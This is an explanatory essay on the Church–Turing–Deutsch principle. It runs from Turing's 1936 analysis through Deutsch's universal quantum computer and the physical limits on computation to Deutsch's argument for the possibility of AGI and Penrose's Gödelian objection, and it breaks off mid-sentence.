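# The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle and the physical possibility of AGI

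## What Church and Turing claimed, and what Deutsch claimed

The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the Oxford physicist David Deutsch proposed as a law of physics in 1985, is that a single universal computer, given the right program, can reproduce exactly the behaviour of any finite physical system. The brain is a physical system, so if the principle is true, some program does what a brain does. Deutsch and others have argued from this that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, must be possible.

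The name combines two different claims. In 1936, the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing wrote about what a person can work out by following rules, whereas Deutsch wrote about what the physical world can do.

### The thesis of 1936

Church and Turing wanted to define precisely what an effective method is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) calls a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, reaches its result in finitely many steps, needs no equipment beyond paper and pencil, and requires no insight from the person carrying it out. Long multiplication is an effective method, and so is the truth-table test for whether a formula of propositional logic is true in every case, although the test becomes impractically long when the formula has more than a few variables.

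In the 1930s, "computer" was still a job title for people who did numerical work by rote. Turing broke down what such a person does into simple steps. The person writes symbols from a finite set on squared paper, sees only a limited number of squares at once, shifts attention only a limited distance at a time, and changes one symbol per step. The next step depends on the symbols in view and the person's "state of mind", and only finitely many states of mind matter. Turing then showed that a very simple machine can do all of this. A Turing machine has a finite control that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time. It scans one by one the squares a person would see at a glance, and its internal state changes when the person's state of mind would.

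Turing also described a universal machine, a single device that can run every program. Its tape holds another Turing machine's instructions and input, and it follows those instructions to do whatever the other machine would have done.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything an effective method can compute. Church had independently reached an equivalent claim using the recursive functions, and Turing soon proved that the two definitions cover the same functions of positive whole numbers. By Church's account, Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's analysis.

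The thesis has content because most functions are not recursive. There are only as many Turing-machine programs as whole numbers, and there are far more functions than that. The standard example of a non-recursive function is the halting function, which is 1 for a Turing machine that eventually stops and 0 for one that runs forever. No Turing machine computes it for every case, so by the thesis no rule-following clerk can either.

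This does not yet tell us anything about other kinds of machines. Turing's student Robin Gandy noticed that Turing's argument depends at crucial points on the calculator being human (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019, *The Church-Turing Thesis*). A person writes one symbol at a time, but a parallel machine could print any number of symbols at once.

### What Deutsch proposed

Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, took Turing's phrase about functions that "would naturally be regarded as computable" and gave it a physical reading: the functions that a real physical system could in principle compute. His own statement of the principle opens "Every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated", and it assigns the simulating to one universal model computing machine that works by finite means. (Deutsch called this the "Church-Turing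 principle" and later the "Turing principle"; other writers added his name.)

"Finitely realizable" is the loosest of the terms. Deutsch requires only that the class include any physical object on which someone could experiment. The universal machine need not exist. It can be an idealization with effectively unlimited memory, as long as physical theory permits it and a finite description specifies it.

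"Perfect simulation" has an exact definition. Deutsch counts as a computing machine any physical system whose motion carries it from an input state to an output state. To compare two such systems, one first labels the ways of preparing each. Labelling outputs takes more care, because nobody can simply read off the state of a quantum system: an experimenter chooses a quantity to measure and gets one of its possible values. The output labels therefore go on pairs, each pair being a quantity together with a value it might take. Write $P_M(v \mid i, A)$ for the probability that machine $M$, prepared with input $i$ and measured for quantity $A$, yields the value $v$. Then $M$ can perfectly simulate a system $S$, under a given labelling, if there is a program for $M$ that makes

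$$P_M(v \mid i, A) = P_S(v \mid i, A) \quad \text{for every } i, A \text{ and } v.$$

Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability one third. A simulator that lights its lamp with probability 0.3333 does not meet the definition, even if more decimal places are added. An ordinary Turing machine does not meet it either. It is deterministic, so it can print the probability but cannot produce the chance event.

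The definition covers only inputs and outputs. Wolman (2015), in *Simulation Quantization*, points out that the simulator's internal motions need not resemble those of the system. Wolman also reports the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's complaint that the principle could refer either to one computer reproducing another or to a computer model approximating a physical process. The complaint seems fairer as a criticism of later paraphrases than of the 1985 paper, where Deutsch explicitly sets approximation aside.

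For "finite means", Deutsch pictures a machine that proceeds in steps, none shorter than some fixed minimum duration, and sets three conditions:

- Only a finite part of the machine moves during any one step, though not always the same part.
- The motion depends only on the state of a finite part.
- A finite statement, for instance a whole number, gives the rule of motion.

Turing machines meet these conditions. But in classical physics, Turing's universal machine does not satisfy the principle, because a classical system has a continuum of possible states and there are only countably many finite inputs for the tape. Deutsch therefore did not specify a machine in the principle, and he proposed a new candidate, his universal quantum computer Q.

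### Four claims that share a name

Two other claims have similar names. The physical Church–Turing thesis is that no physical device can compute a function that a Turing machine cannot. The extended Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine with access to random choices can do whatever any reasonable computing device can, in a time that is at most a polynomial in the device's own running time (its square or cube, say). Computer scientists usually tolerate a slowdown of this size.

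| Claim | Subject | Machine that must keep up | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church–Turing thesis | Functions a person can compute by an effective method | Turing machine | Correct value for every input, however long it takes |
| Physical Church–Turing thesis | Functions any physical device can compute | Turing machine | Correct value for every input, however long it takes |
| Deutsch's principle | Behaviour of every finitely realizable physical system | Some universal machine working by finite means | Identical output statistics for every input and measurement |
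| Extended thesis | Computations of any reasonable device | Turing machine with random choices | Correct output with at most a polynomial slowdown |

Any of these theses can be false while another is true. The extended thesis is the most vulnerable. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors whole numbers in polynomial time, much faster than the best known classical method. If no comparably fast classical method exists, quantum computers violate the extended thesis. They don't violate the physical thesis, because a Turing machine can find the same factors given enough time.

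The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an imaginary device that would solve the halting problem, the accelerating Turing machine, which performs each step in half the time of the step before. Asked about the *n*th Turing machine, it writes 0 on an answer square and simulates that machine. If the simulated machine stops, the accelerating machine changes the 0 to 1. Its steps take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … moments, which never add up to more than 2, so after two moments the answer square holds the right value even if the simulation had infinitely many steps. If somebody could build this machine, the physical thesis would be false. The thesis of 1936 would still stand, because an effective method has to finish in finitely many steps and no clerk could carry out this procedure.

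Such a device would also count against Deutsch's principle, at least with Q as the universal machine, because the only functions on whole numbers that Q can compute are the recursive ones. The device could not replace Q as the universal machine, because its steps keep getting shorter and "finite means" requires a minimum duration for each step.

Nobody knows how to make a computer accelerate in this way, but general relativity may allow a substitute. Copeland and Shagrir describe a scheme by István Németi and colleagues in which an ordinary computer stays on Earth and runs the simulation while an observer travels towards a slowly rotating black hole. Gravity slows the observer's clock without limit relative to the computer's, so the computer's endless future fits into a finite stretch of the observer's time. If the simulated machine ever stops, the computer sends a signal, which the observer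 receives before that stretch is over. If no signal arrives by then, the machine never stops. Copeland and Shagrir say it is highly controversial to suggest that humans might build such a system, but they use it to argue that the physical thesis is independent of the 1936 one.

### Gandy and Wolfram

Before Deutsch, Gandy had asked what machines in general can compute. In 1980 he separated that question from Turing's and tried to answer it for discrete, deterministic mechanical devices. He proposed four principles that any such device must obey, which *Practical intractability* (2012) lays out. One requires that the device be described by a class of possible states and an operation that takes each state to the next. Another limits how deeply parts can nest within parts, and a third requires that the parts fit together in a unique way. The last, local causality, requires that the next state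 be put together from bounded pieces of the present one. Gandy proved from these principles that a Turing machine can compute everything the device does.

*Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) notes that Gandy's simulation cannot work without the principle of local causality. Turing had justified the equivalent limit by how much a human being can take in at once, whereas Gandy appealed to relativity. Gandy observed that his result fails for some machines in a Newtonian world, where rigid rods can have any length and messengers can travel at any speed. He also excluded analogue machines. So even in this early version, whether the physical claim is true depends on which physics is true. Arrighi and Dowek (2011) later proved a quantum version of the theorem in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*. They count a bounded density and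 a bounded velocity of information among the postulates behind Gandy's original theorem.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram named almost the same conditions in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, published in February 1985. He expected universal computers to be able to simulate any physical system, provided that physical systems hold only a finite density of information and that information travels at a finite rate in a space with finitely many dimensions. The intuition is that a finite region then holds a finite amount of information and only a finite neighbourhood can affect it within a given time, so a computer can keep track of both. Deutsch's paper came out in July 1985, though the Royal Society had received it in July 1984. Copeland and Shagrir treat the two proposals as independent.

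Some writers therefore speak of a Church–Turing–Deutsch–Wolfram thesis. As Copeland and Shagrir state it, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Deutsch's own principle requires the simulation to be perfect and does not specify a Turing machine.

### Why Deutsch calls it empirical

No experiment could establish that a system violates the principle, because a universal computer has infinitely many possible programs and the experiment would have to show that none of them simulates the system. Deutsch grants this but replies that other physical principles are in the same position. No observation taken alone contradicts the conservation of energy, because the principle does not specify how to measure energy. Under the third law of thermodynamics, no finite process can bring a system's temperature or entropy to zero. A temperature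 measurement could not refute this, because no thermometer of finite accuracy could tell absolute zero from a temperature slightly above it.

On Deutsch's account, experiments test principles indirectly, through more specific theories. Whether a theory contradicts the principle is a matter of logic alone. If a theory that contradicts it makes testable predictions and survives the crucial tests, physicists should regard the principle as refuted. If all the well-tested theories obey the principle, it gains support and can guide the search for new ones.

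Deutsch gives the example of a theory which implies that a certain device F can decide, within a specified time, whether any given program halts. An ordinary computer can run programs and list those that have halted so far. If F ever declared that a program on this list would never halt, the theory would be false. If F never made this mistake and the theory's other predictions held up, physicists would have reason to believe the theory and reject the physical thesis. Deutsch argues that they could trust F even on programs that run forever, where nobody can check its answers. He compares F to a pocket calculator, which people trust because they trust the physical theory behind its design, since checking it only compares one machine with another.

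This makes the principle testable in a reasonable sense, but its standing also depends on theories whose interpretation is unfinished. General relativity is as well tested as any theory in physics, and some of its solutions appear to allow Németi's scheme. Nobody yet knows whether nature contains the right spacetimes or whether the signal would arrive intact. Copeland and Shagrir surveyed physical versions of the thesis in general and found no evidence that the actual universe violates even the strongest of them, but they thought it premature to assert that any is true.

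### Does the principle underlie the thesis?

Deutsch also claimed that his principle was implicit in the 1936 thesis. He argued that the laws of physics determine which functions anyone can compute. People can add and multiply, with or without calculators, because those laws happen to permit physical models of addition and multiplication. If they did not, these functions would be non-computable. Mathematicians might still know of them and mention them in proofs, but could not compute them. He wrote that it would be hard to call a function "naturally" computable if nothing in nature could compute it, or to deny it that label if something in nature could.

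The philosopher Christopher Timpson rejects this. In *Quantum Information Theory and The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2004), he calls the second half of that remark a play on words. Turing meant "computable by a human being", and reading the phrase as "computable by some physical object" changes the subject. Timpson also argues that Deutsch leaves out the mathematics. Physics determines which physical state can follow which, but mathematics determines whether a sequence of states amounts to a computation, and of what function. The abstract universal machine supplies the definition. On this view, a universal machine can perform every computation because nothing else would count as one, not because of a lucky fact about the world.

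That last step looks like the weakest part of the case. Timpson accepts that if relativistic computers of Németi's kind were physically possible, we would have to extend our notion of what is computable to include what they do. A discovery in physics would then change the definition, which is close to what Deutsch had in mind. Timpson also grants that a definition of computing is of practical interest only if physical processes can carry out the steps it describes.

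His point about evidence is much harder to answer. Timpson (2006), in *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory*, notes that the usual support for the 1936 thesis is that many independent attempts to define effective calculability all arrived at the same class of functions. This agreement shows that Church and Turing captured an intuitive notion extremely well, but it has no bearing on what black holes, molecules or quantum computers can do. A clerk is a physical system, so if no physical device can outdo a Turing machine, then no clerk can. The reverse doesn't follow, because the limits of clerks set no limit on other devices. The near-universal acceptance of the Church–Turing thesis therefore doesn't support Deutsch's principle, and the case for the principle has to come from physics.

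## How Deutsch argued that a quantum computer can simulate any finite system

A Turing machine has too few finite inputs to match the continuum of states of a classical system, even one as simple as a pendulum. Programmers simulate a pendulum by rounding its starting angle, but Deutsch's definition rules out approximation. Deutsch kept the principle and looked for a machine that runs on quantum theory, since classical physics is false.

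Two physicists had come close to describing such a computer before Deutsch. In 1982 Paul Benioff described a computer that obeys quantum mechanics but shows no quantum behaviour at the end of any step, so a Turing machine can simulate it perfectly. In the same year Richard Feynman proposed a "universal quantum simulator", a lattice of two-state particles whose interactions the user can choose freely. Deutsch objected that the user programs Feynman's device by giving it new laws of motion. A computer in Deutsch's sense has one fixed law, and the user programs it only by preparing it in a suitable state.

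### The machine Q

Deutsch's universal quantum computer, Q, has a processor made of finitely many two-state units and an unlimited memory made of more of them. Any one computation uses only a finite part of the memory. A two-state unit, now called a qubit, can be in the state $|0\rangle$, in the state $|1\rangle$, or in a superposition

$$a|0\rangle + b|1\rangle, \qquad |a|^2 + |b|^2 = 1,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are complex numbers called amplitudes. Someone who measures the unit finds 0 with probability $|a|^2$ and 1 with probability $|b|^2$. A further variable, the address, records which memory unit the processor is scanning, like the position of the head on a Turing machine's tape.

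A single rule $U$ governs every step of the machine. It is unitary, meaning it acts linearly on the amplitudes, keeps the probabilities summing to 1, and can be reversed. To meet the requirement of finite means, Deutsch let only the processor and the scanned memory unit take part in a step, after which the address moves one place forwards or backwards (or both, in superposition). A reversible Turing machine is the special case in which every unit is a definite 0 or 1 at the end of each step. Charles Bennett had proved in 1973 that reversible machines can compute everything Turing's can, so Q can too, even though its steps must be reversible.

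A Turing machine has halted when two consecutive states are the same, but this never happens in a reversible machine like Deutsch's that has done anything non-trivial. The user can't check progress by reading the memory either, because a measurement would disturb the superposition. Deutsch therefore set aside one unit of the processor as a flag, which the program sets to 1 when it finishes and which the user can check from time to time. In *Deutsch's Universal Quantum Turing Machine (Revisited)* (2008), Fouché, Heidema and colleagues point out that he seems to have wanted the flag to stay free of quantum correlations with the rest of the machine, and that nothing guarantees this. In *Halting in quantum Turing computation* (2007), the same group concluded that the scheme appears to be correct, "but not exactly as originally intended".

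### From one-bit rotations to every quantum change

Q can run all the programs of a universal Turing machine. Deutsch added eight operations that act on a single memory unit: four basic ones and their inverses. One of the four is the rotation

$$V_0 = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & \sin\alpha \\ -\sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\alpha$ is an irrational multiple of π. Another is a similar rotation with imaginary numbers off the diagonal, and the other two multiply the amplitude of $|0\rangle$ or of $|1\rangle$ by $e^{i\alpha}$, a complex number of size 1 (a "phase").

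Because $\alpha$ is an irrational multiple of π, repeated rotations never return exactly to the start but come as close as one likes to every angle. If $\alpha$ is one radian, for example, 44 rotations make seven full circles plus about one degree, so a program that repeats this block of 44 can turn the unit in steps of about one degree. Longer blocks give finer steps. Q can combine the eight operations to approximate any unitary change of one unit.

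Several units together are harder, because a state of $L$ units has $2^L$ amplitudes and usually does not split into separate states of the individual units. Deutsch sketched a proof by induction. Assume that Q can approximate every unitary change of $L-1$ units. For $L$ units the argument then runs:

1. Any reshuffling of the $2^L$ basis states (the strings of definite 0s and 1s) is an ordinary reversible computation, so Q can do it exactly.
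2. A program for $L-1$ units can give phases to the basis states, but two states that differ only in the remaining unit get the same phase. Mixing such programs with reshufflings breaks up these pairs, and Q can then approximate any assignment of phases.
3. Any state of $L$ units has the form $c_0|0\rangle|\psi_0\rangle + c_1|1\rangle|\psi_1\rangle$, where $\psi_0$ and $\psi_1$ are states of the other $L-1$ units. By assumption, Q has one program that takes $\psi_0$ to all zeros and another that does so for $\psi_1$. It runs one or the other depending on the first unit, and then rotates the first unit to zero as well.
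4. Every unitary change has a full set of states, its eigenvectors, that it only multiplies by a phase. For each eigenvector in turn, Q takes it to all zeros, applies the right phase to the all-zero state and to no other, and reverses the first operation.

So Q can imitate any other quantum computer as closely as desired, but not perfectly. No other choice of the eight operations would make the imitation perfect. Müller explains in *Strongly Universal Quantum Turing Machines and Invariance of Kolmogorov Complexity* that one machine's basic operations may be algebraically independent of another's, in which case no finite sequence of the first machine's operations exactly equals the second's.

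### From approximate to perfect simulation

Deutsch used the third law of thermodynamics to close the gap. A system with no correlations to anything outside it would have zero entropy. Under the third law, no finite process can reach zero entropy, so nobody can prepare such a system. Nobody can completely switch off a system's interaction with its surroundings either. Every real system is therefore at least slightly noisy.

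Physicists describe a noisy system by a density matrix $\rho$, a table of numbers that covers both superposition and ordinary randomness. Its motion is a map $S$ from the initial table to the final one:

$$S(\rho) = \mathrm{Tr}_B\left[\,U(\rho \otimes \beta)\,U^\dagger\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is the state of the surroundings, $U$ is a unitary change of system and surroundings together, and $\mathrm{Tr}_B$ discards the surroundings afterwards. (The universe as a whole still evolves unitarily. Deutsch calls the alternative "a heresy".)

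If the system has a finite-dimensional state space, meaning that a measurement can distinguish only finitely many states, then finitely many numbers fix $S$, and each possible motion is a point in a finite-dimensional space. Motions of a perfectly isolated system lie on the edge of the region of possible motions, as do motions in which some transition has a probability of exactly zero. Noise rules out both kinds and leaves an open set, in which every point has other possible motions on all sides. Q's finite programs produce motions arbitrarily close to every point in this set, so finitely many of these motions enclose any target, and the target is a weighted average of them. If Q picks one of them at random with the right weights, the output statistics match the target's exactly.

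A biased coin shows how this works in one dimension. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability $p$, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4, and that Q has programs for coins with biases of exactly 0.3 and 0.4. Let Q run the first program with probability $w$ and the second with probability $1-w$. The result is heads with probability

$$0.3\,w + 0.4\,(1-w) = p \quad \text{when} \quad w = 4 - 10p.$$

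For $p = 0.37$ the weight is 0.3. The trick needs one coin biased above the target and one below, so it could not produce a coin that always lands heads by mixing coins that sometimes land tails. Deutsch therefore needs the third law to rule out probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. He also suggested taking the principle as more fundamental and deriving the third law from it together with quantum theory. The idea is attractive, but anyone who adopts it can no longer use the third law as independent support for the principle.

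### Where the weights come from

The weak spot in the argument is $w$. If $p$ is a computable number, one whose digits a Turing machine can print one after another, then $w$ is computable too, and Q can produce it from fair coin flips. Q generates a random number one binary digit at a time, flipping a coin for each, and stops at the first digit that differs from the corresponding digit of $w$. This takes two flips on average, and Deutsch accepts any program whose average running time is finite. The same reasoning extends to larger noisy systems if the numbers describing their motion are computable, so a finite program can simulate those systems perfectly.

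If $p$ is not computable, mixing alone does not solve the problem, because the weight $w = 4 - 10p$ is not computable either. Deutsch therefore puts the weight into the input. The user prepares a memory unit in the state $\cos\theta\,|0\rangle + \sin\theta\,|1\rangle$, which gives 0 with probability $\cos^2\theta$, and sets the angle so that $\cos^2\theta = w$. Deutsch counts the "whole continuum" of such states as valid programs.

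It is hard to see how such a program is finitely specified, since its angle has infinitely many digits and no finite rule produces them. The Turing machine failed the principle because it has only countably many finite inputs, and Q passes because its inputs may come from a continuum. A Turing machine with an extra coin that the user could set to any bias would simulate this coin just as well. Fouché and colleagues similarly argue that there is no reasonable way to finitely describe machines with non-computable probabilities in their rules. They add that if we allowed such probabilities, a probabilistic machine could decide membership of any set of whole numbers, because someone could encode the answers in the digits of a probability.

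Deutsch also holds the simulator, Q, to a looser standard than the system it simulates. He admits that Q's strictly unitary motion is unphysical, for the same reason that no real system is perfectly isolated. His principle allows an idealized machine only if physical theory permits it, and the third law of thermodynamics seems to forbid Q.

Computable numbers lie arbitrarily close to every number, so no finite series of coin tosses could show that a coin's bias is non-computable. No experiment could therefore distinguish the perfect version of the principle from the approximate one here. Later statements often drop the demand for perfection, which makes the principle much easier to defend. Deutsch, in *Physics, Philosophy and Quantum Technology*, describes universality as simulation "with arbitrary accuracy", and Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, states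 the principle itself in that form.

### Is Q really universal?

The induction also has a gap. It repeatedly joins programs end to end, and Deutsch assumed that any two valid programs combine into a third. Yu Shi objected in *Remarks on Universal Quantum Computer* that nobody had proved this. After the first program has run, the fixed rule $U$ alone must make the machine start the second.

*Quantum Complexity Theory* (Bernstein and Vazirani, 1997) gave a much more careful construction. Its universal machine takes a description of another quantum Turing machine, an input, a number of steps $T$ and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, and produces a state within $\varepsilon$ of the one the other machine would have reached. Its running time is at most polynomial in $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the length of the input, whereas the overhead of Deutsch's construction grows exponentially with $T$. The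 machine needs only one quantum operation, a rotation of a single bit. The paper also showed that a computation of $T$ steps requires amplitudes accurate to only about $\log T$ bits. This answers the worry that a quantum computer is an analogue device whose power depends on infinitely precise settings. It does not answer the same worry about Deutsch's non-computable weights, which do have to be infinitely precise.

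Fouché and colleagues still concluded that nobody had shown a universal quantum Turing machine to exist. A classical universal Turing machine imitates any other Turing machine exactly, for as long as the other runs. Bernstein and Vazirani's machine is only approximate, and the user has to set the number of steps in advance, after which the simulation may become less accurate. Deutsch allows arbitrary amplitudes in his machines' rules, so there are uncountably many such machines, and no machine with finite programs could match them all.

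Müller removed the need to set the number of steps by proving that one quantum Turing machine can simulate any other until the other halts, and then itself halt with certainty. The output is still approximate, but the user can make the error as small as desired. This inexactness is the main remaining objection, though it isn't serious for anyone who accepts the approximate version of the principle.

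### What a Turing machine can do with Q

Q computes no more functions on whole numbers than a Turing machine does because, as Arrighi and Dowek put it, one can always simulate a quantum computer with pen and paper by multiplying matrices, though very inefficiently. For $n$ units, the matrices act on $2^n$ amplitudes. A Turing machine can therefore calculate Q's output probabilities to any accuracy and, given random bits, print outcomes with nearly the same probabilities.

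A Turing machine still cannot replace Q in every experiment. Q can output two units in the joint state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, one after the other, and let the user choose a measurement on each as it appears. John Bell proved in 1964 that no classical system can reproduce the resulting correlations, even approximately, if each unit has to respond without information about the measurement on the other. A Turing machine can calculate the statistics of this experiment, but it cannot output two units that produce them.

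### Motions that quantum theory permits

Q's limits are not automatically the limits of quantum theory. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 that the textbook rules require only that a motion be unitary, and that some unitary motions compute the halting function. Arrighi and Dowek write Nielsen's example as

$$U|i, b\rangle = |i,\; h(i) \oplus b\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the halting function, $b$ is a single bit and $\oplus$ flips it when $h(i) = 1$, that is, when the $i$th Turing machine halts. Doing this twice restores the original state, so the motion is reversible, and it is unitary. If a laboratory could carry it out, the physical Church–Turing thesis would be false.

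Arrighi and Dowek asked which physical assumptions would exclude such motions. Their quantum version of Gandy's theorem uses six:

- The laws are the same everywhere in space.
- They are the same at all times.
- Each finite region has a finite-dimensional state space, with amplitudes from a number system made of the fractions and finitely many additions such as √2.
- Information travels at a bounded speed.
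- All but a finite region starts out in a fixed "quiescent" state, and empty regions stay quiescent until something reaches them.
- The motion of the whole is unitary.

These assumptions imply that a Turing machine can compute the state after any number of steps. The proof divides space into equal cubes. Arrighi, Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner had earlier proved that a unitary evolution with a bounded speed of information breaks up into local operations. Each cube undergoes the same operations because the laws are the same everywhere, and only finitely many cubes are active at a time, so a computer can work through them all.

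Without these assumptions, physical systems can behave in non-computable ways. If the laws contain a non-computable amplitude, repeated measurements reveal its digits. Open systems can also behave non-computably. Arrighi and Dowek imagine a random process in which two cells each come out as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The two results are correlated exactly when the distance between the cells belongs to a set that no Turing machine can decide, so someone who repeated the experiment at a given distance could find out whether that distance is in the set.

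This example doesn't undermine Deutsch's argument, even though the argument makes every real system open, because the example needs unlimited distances and his proof covers one finite-dimensional system at a time. Such a system can distinguish only finitely many inputs, and a Turing machine can store any finite table of answers. The restriction to finite dimensions therefore excludes most kinds of hypercomputation by assumption.

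It is unclear whether anyone could use Nielsen's motions. Nielsen also described a measurement whose possible results encode the halting function. Timpson argues that an experimenter would have to know the halting function already to pick the right apparatus from a shelf of similar ones with different labels on their dials.

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a complete theory of physics must contain truths that no algorithm can derive, and concludes that no computer could simulate the universe. The conclusion doesn't follow, because a simulation can compute each state from the one before without proving every truth about where the sequence leads. For example, any laptop can run Conway's Game of Life, a pattern of cells that evolves on a grid by a simple rule, even though the game can imitate any Turing machine and so no program can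 answer every question about its long-term behaviour. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) argues more generally that the universe would be impossible to simulate only if it had to solve an undecidable problem to get from one state to the next, and that nobody has shown that any proposed device of this kind is physically realizable. The paper is less convincing when it attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis, which is about human calculators. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), like Copeland and Shagrir, leaves open which physical version of the thesis is correct, if any is.

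### Fields, black holes and gravity

Deutsch claimed only that quantum theory is compatible with his principle. He wrote that whether nature obeys it "must remain open" until physicists better understand the state space and dynamics of the universe. Critics who call the principle a conjecture about physics, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) does, agree with him on this point.

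The main uncertainty is that Deutsch's proof covers only systems with finite-dimensional state spaces. In ordinary quantum mechanics, even a single particle on a line has an infinite-dimensional state space. So does one mode of the electromagnetic field in quantum field theory, the framework for particle physics, because it can hold any number of photons. The proof doesn't cover either system as physicists normally describe it.

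To bridge the gap he cited a result from the thermodynamics of black holes. According to Jacob Bekenstein's work, a system enclosed by a surface of area $A$ has at most

$$N(A) = \exp\left(\frac{Ac^3}{4\hbar G}\right)$$

distinguishable accessible states, where $c$ is the speed of light, $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $G$ is the gravitational constant. For a surface of one square metre the exponent is about $10^{69}$. The number of states is enormous but finite, so if the bound is right, the infinities of field theory are a feature of the description and every bounded system falls within the proof. Deutsch made this conditional on the theory of black-hole thermodynamics being trustworthy. Arrighi and Dowek raise a further doubt about the assumption of finite information density: it may be impossible to divide space into finite-dimensional pieces without giving up other symmetries,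 such as the equivalence of all directions.

Whether field theory is computable is therefore a separate question from whether finite quantum systems are. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) likewise treats the physical Church–Turing thesis as a different claim for each physical theory, which may be true for some theories and false for others.

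Gravity could raise another problem. In general relativity, the distribution of matter determines which events can influence which, and in quantum theory, quantities that can vary can also be indefinite. *Quantum gravity computers* (Hardy, 2008) argues that a theory combining the two will probably have indefinite causal structure, in which there is sometimes no fact about whether one event could have influenced another. A computer that relied on this could not run through a sequence of time steps the way Turing machines and Q do, and Deutsch's definition of finite means assumes such a sequence. Hardy doesn't show that this computer could compute anything a Turing machine cannot, and he expects that someone who knew the laws governing it could still calculate its behavior. But if he is right about causal structure, physicists would need a new definition of finite means before they could say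 whether the principle is true.

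## The argument from the principle to human-level AI

Deutsch applied the principle to AI in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon. In the abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he complains that research on AGI has made no progress in sixty years, but asserts that AGI "must be possible". His reason is the universality of computation, which he calls a deep property of the laws of physics. He means that, given enough time and memory, some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate "in arbitrarily fine detail" whatever those laws require physical objects to do.

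The essay moves quickly from there to thinking machines. Written out, the argument is:

1. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
2. A human brain is a finite physical system.
3. A good enough simulation of a generally intelligent brain is itself generally intelligent.
4. Therefore, some program is an AGI.

The conclusion is only that such a program exists. It could be true even if nobody ever found the program or had a computer fast enough to run it.

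### What Deutsch had proved

In the full essay, Deutsch writes that universality was only a conjecture until he "proved it" in the 1980s using quantum theory. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the line and calls it a little arrogant. In the 1985 paper, however, Deutsch argued only that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, and he left open whether nature obeys it.

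Deutsch's later talk, *The Mathematicians' Misconception* (2018), helps to reconcile the two. He again says that he proved universality, but "from quantum theory", and he insists that nobody could prove it from logic alone. He also expects another theory to replace quantum theory one day. A proof of this kind is only as secure as the physics it starts from, so "AGI must be possible" should be qualified with "if quantum theory is right about brains". Most physicists would grant that condition. In 1985 Deutsch was cautious about the state space and dynamics of the universe, which physicists understand far less well than ordinary matter at body temperature.

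### Penrose's objection

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who communicated Deutsch's 1985 paper to the Royal Society, does not accept the principle. He thinks that brains depend on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. He reverses Deutsch's argument. As *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms* reconstructs his reasoning, if computable laws governed all of biology, a large enough program would contain artificial mathematicians equal to human ones. Penrose believes that no program can equal a human mathematician, so he concludes that some of these laws are not computable.

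His evidence comes from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, considers claims that a particular computation never stops. Many theorems have this form. For example, every whole number is the sum of four squares, so a computer searching for an exception would search forever. Suppose that an algorithm $A$ captured every method by which people can establish such claims, and that it never made a mistake. In Turing's version, the argument then goes as follows:

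- List all the computations that take one whole number as input: $C_0(n), C_1(n), C_2(n)$ and so on. Given the numbers $k$ and $n$, $A$ stops only if it has established that $C_k(n)$ never stops.
- Give $A$ the same number twice. $A(n,n)$ depends on only one number, so it is somewhere on the list. Call its position $k$, so that $A(n,n) = C_k(n)$ for every $n$.
- Now let $n$ be $k$, which gives $A(k,k) = C_k(k)$. If this computation stopped, $A$ would have established that it never stops, which is a contradiction. So it never stops, and $A$ can never establish that it doesn't.
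- A person who trusts $A$ can follow this reasoning and see that $C_k(k)$ never stops. So $A$ did not capture every human method after all.

The mathematics is correct, but most critics dispute the assumption that people could know which algorithm they run and that it is sound. *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* points out that a mathematician who does not know the details of the algorithm can conclude only that some such $k$ exists. Penrose has not ruled out that an algorithm could reach this weaker conclusion too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), asks why the machine has to be infallible when no human mathematician is. He also gives the example "Penrose will never affirm this statement", which Penrose cannot affirm without contradicting himself, though anyone else can, including an AI program.

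Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that what matters is the ideal of truth they measure themselves against. He takes more seriously the objection that they may follow an algorithm they don't know, which he says was Gödel's own reservation. His short answer is that natural selection could not have produced such an algorithm. People can see that Goodstein's theorem is true, for instance, although it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and this ability was of no use to our remote ancestors. But selection could have favoured a general ability to reason, which people much later applied to mathematics. Penrose himself gives this kind of explanation for conscious understanding, which he thinks evolved because it was useful.

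Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion, which *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) makes precise. Either the brain contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, or there are true statements of arithmetic that human reasoners cannot prove. Penrose's conclusion follows only if the second possibility is false, but that possibility seems perfectly likely. Critics disagree about exactly where he goes wrong, and *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), which is sympathetic to Penrose, quotes the philosopher John Burgess on this point.

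Penrose also needs a physical process that is not computable. He proposes that a superposition of two different arrangements of mass collapses into one of them after a time of about

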